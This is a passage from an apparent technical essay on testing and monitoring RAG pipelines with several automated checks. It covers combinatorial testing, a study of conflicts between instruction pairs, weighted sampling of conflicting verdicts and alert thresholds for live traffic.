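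The evidence for this method comes from conventional software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none required more than six. According to *Combinatorial testing*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, nobody has since found a failure that required more than six.

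Testing only pairs of factors isn't always enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, such tests found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, though it notes that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

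The method is harder to apply to conflicting verdicts. A conventional fault usually appears every time its conditions are met, so one test can reveal it. Checks conflict only some of the time, so measuring how often they do takes hundreds of questions for each of the six configurations. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method suits factors with a few distinct values, and may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on a sequence of events. A RAG conversation is such a sequence, and a question can be worded in many ways. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns deep-learning systems, adds that existing methods of this kind aim for coverage and don't model how an interaction changes the system's behaviour.

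### A test of 231 pairs

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested every pair in a set of 22 instructions, such as "use at most 50 words". Software could check whether a response obeyed each one. They compared how often a model followed both instructions with the rate expected if the two were independent:

$$I = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

Of the 231 instruction pairs, 15 were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. About 12% of the other 216 failed significantly more often than expected. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section on assumptions. It always complied when given either instruction alone but never followed both together, although a response could satisfy both. Testing each instruction separately would not have revealed this failure.

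But conflicts between pairs of instructions didn't predict how well a model followed many at once. GPT-5 mini had the fewest pair conflicts of the three models tested, yet with 20 instructions it followed only 20% of them, while Sonnet followed 60%. The paper attributes this to the accumulation of instructions rather than to particular pairs. Checks that run separately don't all have to be satisfied in the same response, so the result may not apply to them. It is still a reason to test the full pipeline as well as pairs of checks.

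### Sampling conflicts on purpose

Since conflicts identify exchanges on which at least one check may be wrong, it makes sense to label more of them than their share of traffic. The developer then has to weight the results. Suppose the checks conflict in 20% of exchanges, and a reviewer labels 400 conflicts and 400 agreements. If 30% of the answers with conflicts are wrong and 5% of the others, the overall error rate is

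$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

Without weights, the same labels would give 17.5%.

A developer who labelled only conflicts would learn nothing about errors that every check misses. In this example, two fifths of all wrong answers are ones on which the checks agree, even though such answers have a low error rate. The developer therefore also has to label a random sample of agreements.

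### Monitoring live traffic

Sculley and colleagues argue that testing individual components and the whole system isn't sufficient when the world keeps changing, and they recommend monitoring the live system too. A simple way to monitor a pipeline with several checks is to count how often each combination of verdicts occurs, which requires no labels.

Suppose high certainty, low faithfulness and "unanswerable" normally occur together in 4% of 1,000 daily exchanges. The expected count is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. An alert set at three standard deviations from the expected count would go off at 59 or more, or at 21 or fewer. With one such alert for each of the eight patterns, chance alone would cause about eight false alerts a year in total, which is probably tolerable.

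An alert shows that something has changed but not what. A new product may have brought in questions that the documents don't cover, or a provider may have updated a model. The counts can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, just as Xu and Wu found large changes despite small differences in average scores. Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean the checks have improved, since their errors may only have become more correlated.

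*Test Before You Deploy* argues that a team needs to detect changes and agree in advance how to respond to them. It proposes sets of tests for each kind of risk in the application, with limits that trigger a review when a new version crosses them. For a pattern count, the team could agree to label 50 recent exchanges with that pattern and compare their error rate with the old one. A sample of 50 has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so it would reveal only a large change, but the labelling would take less than three hours.
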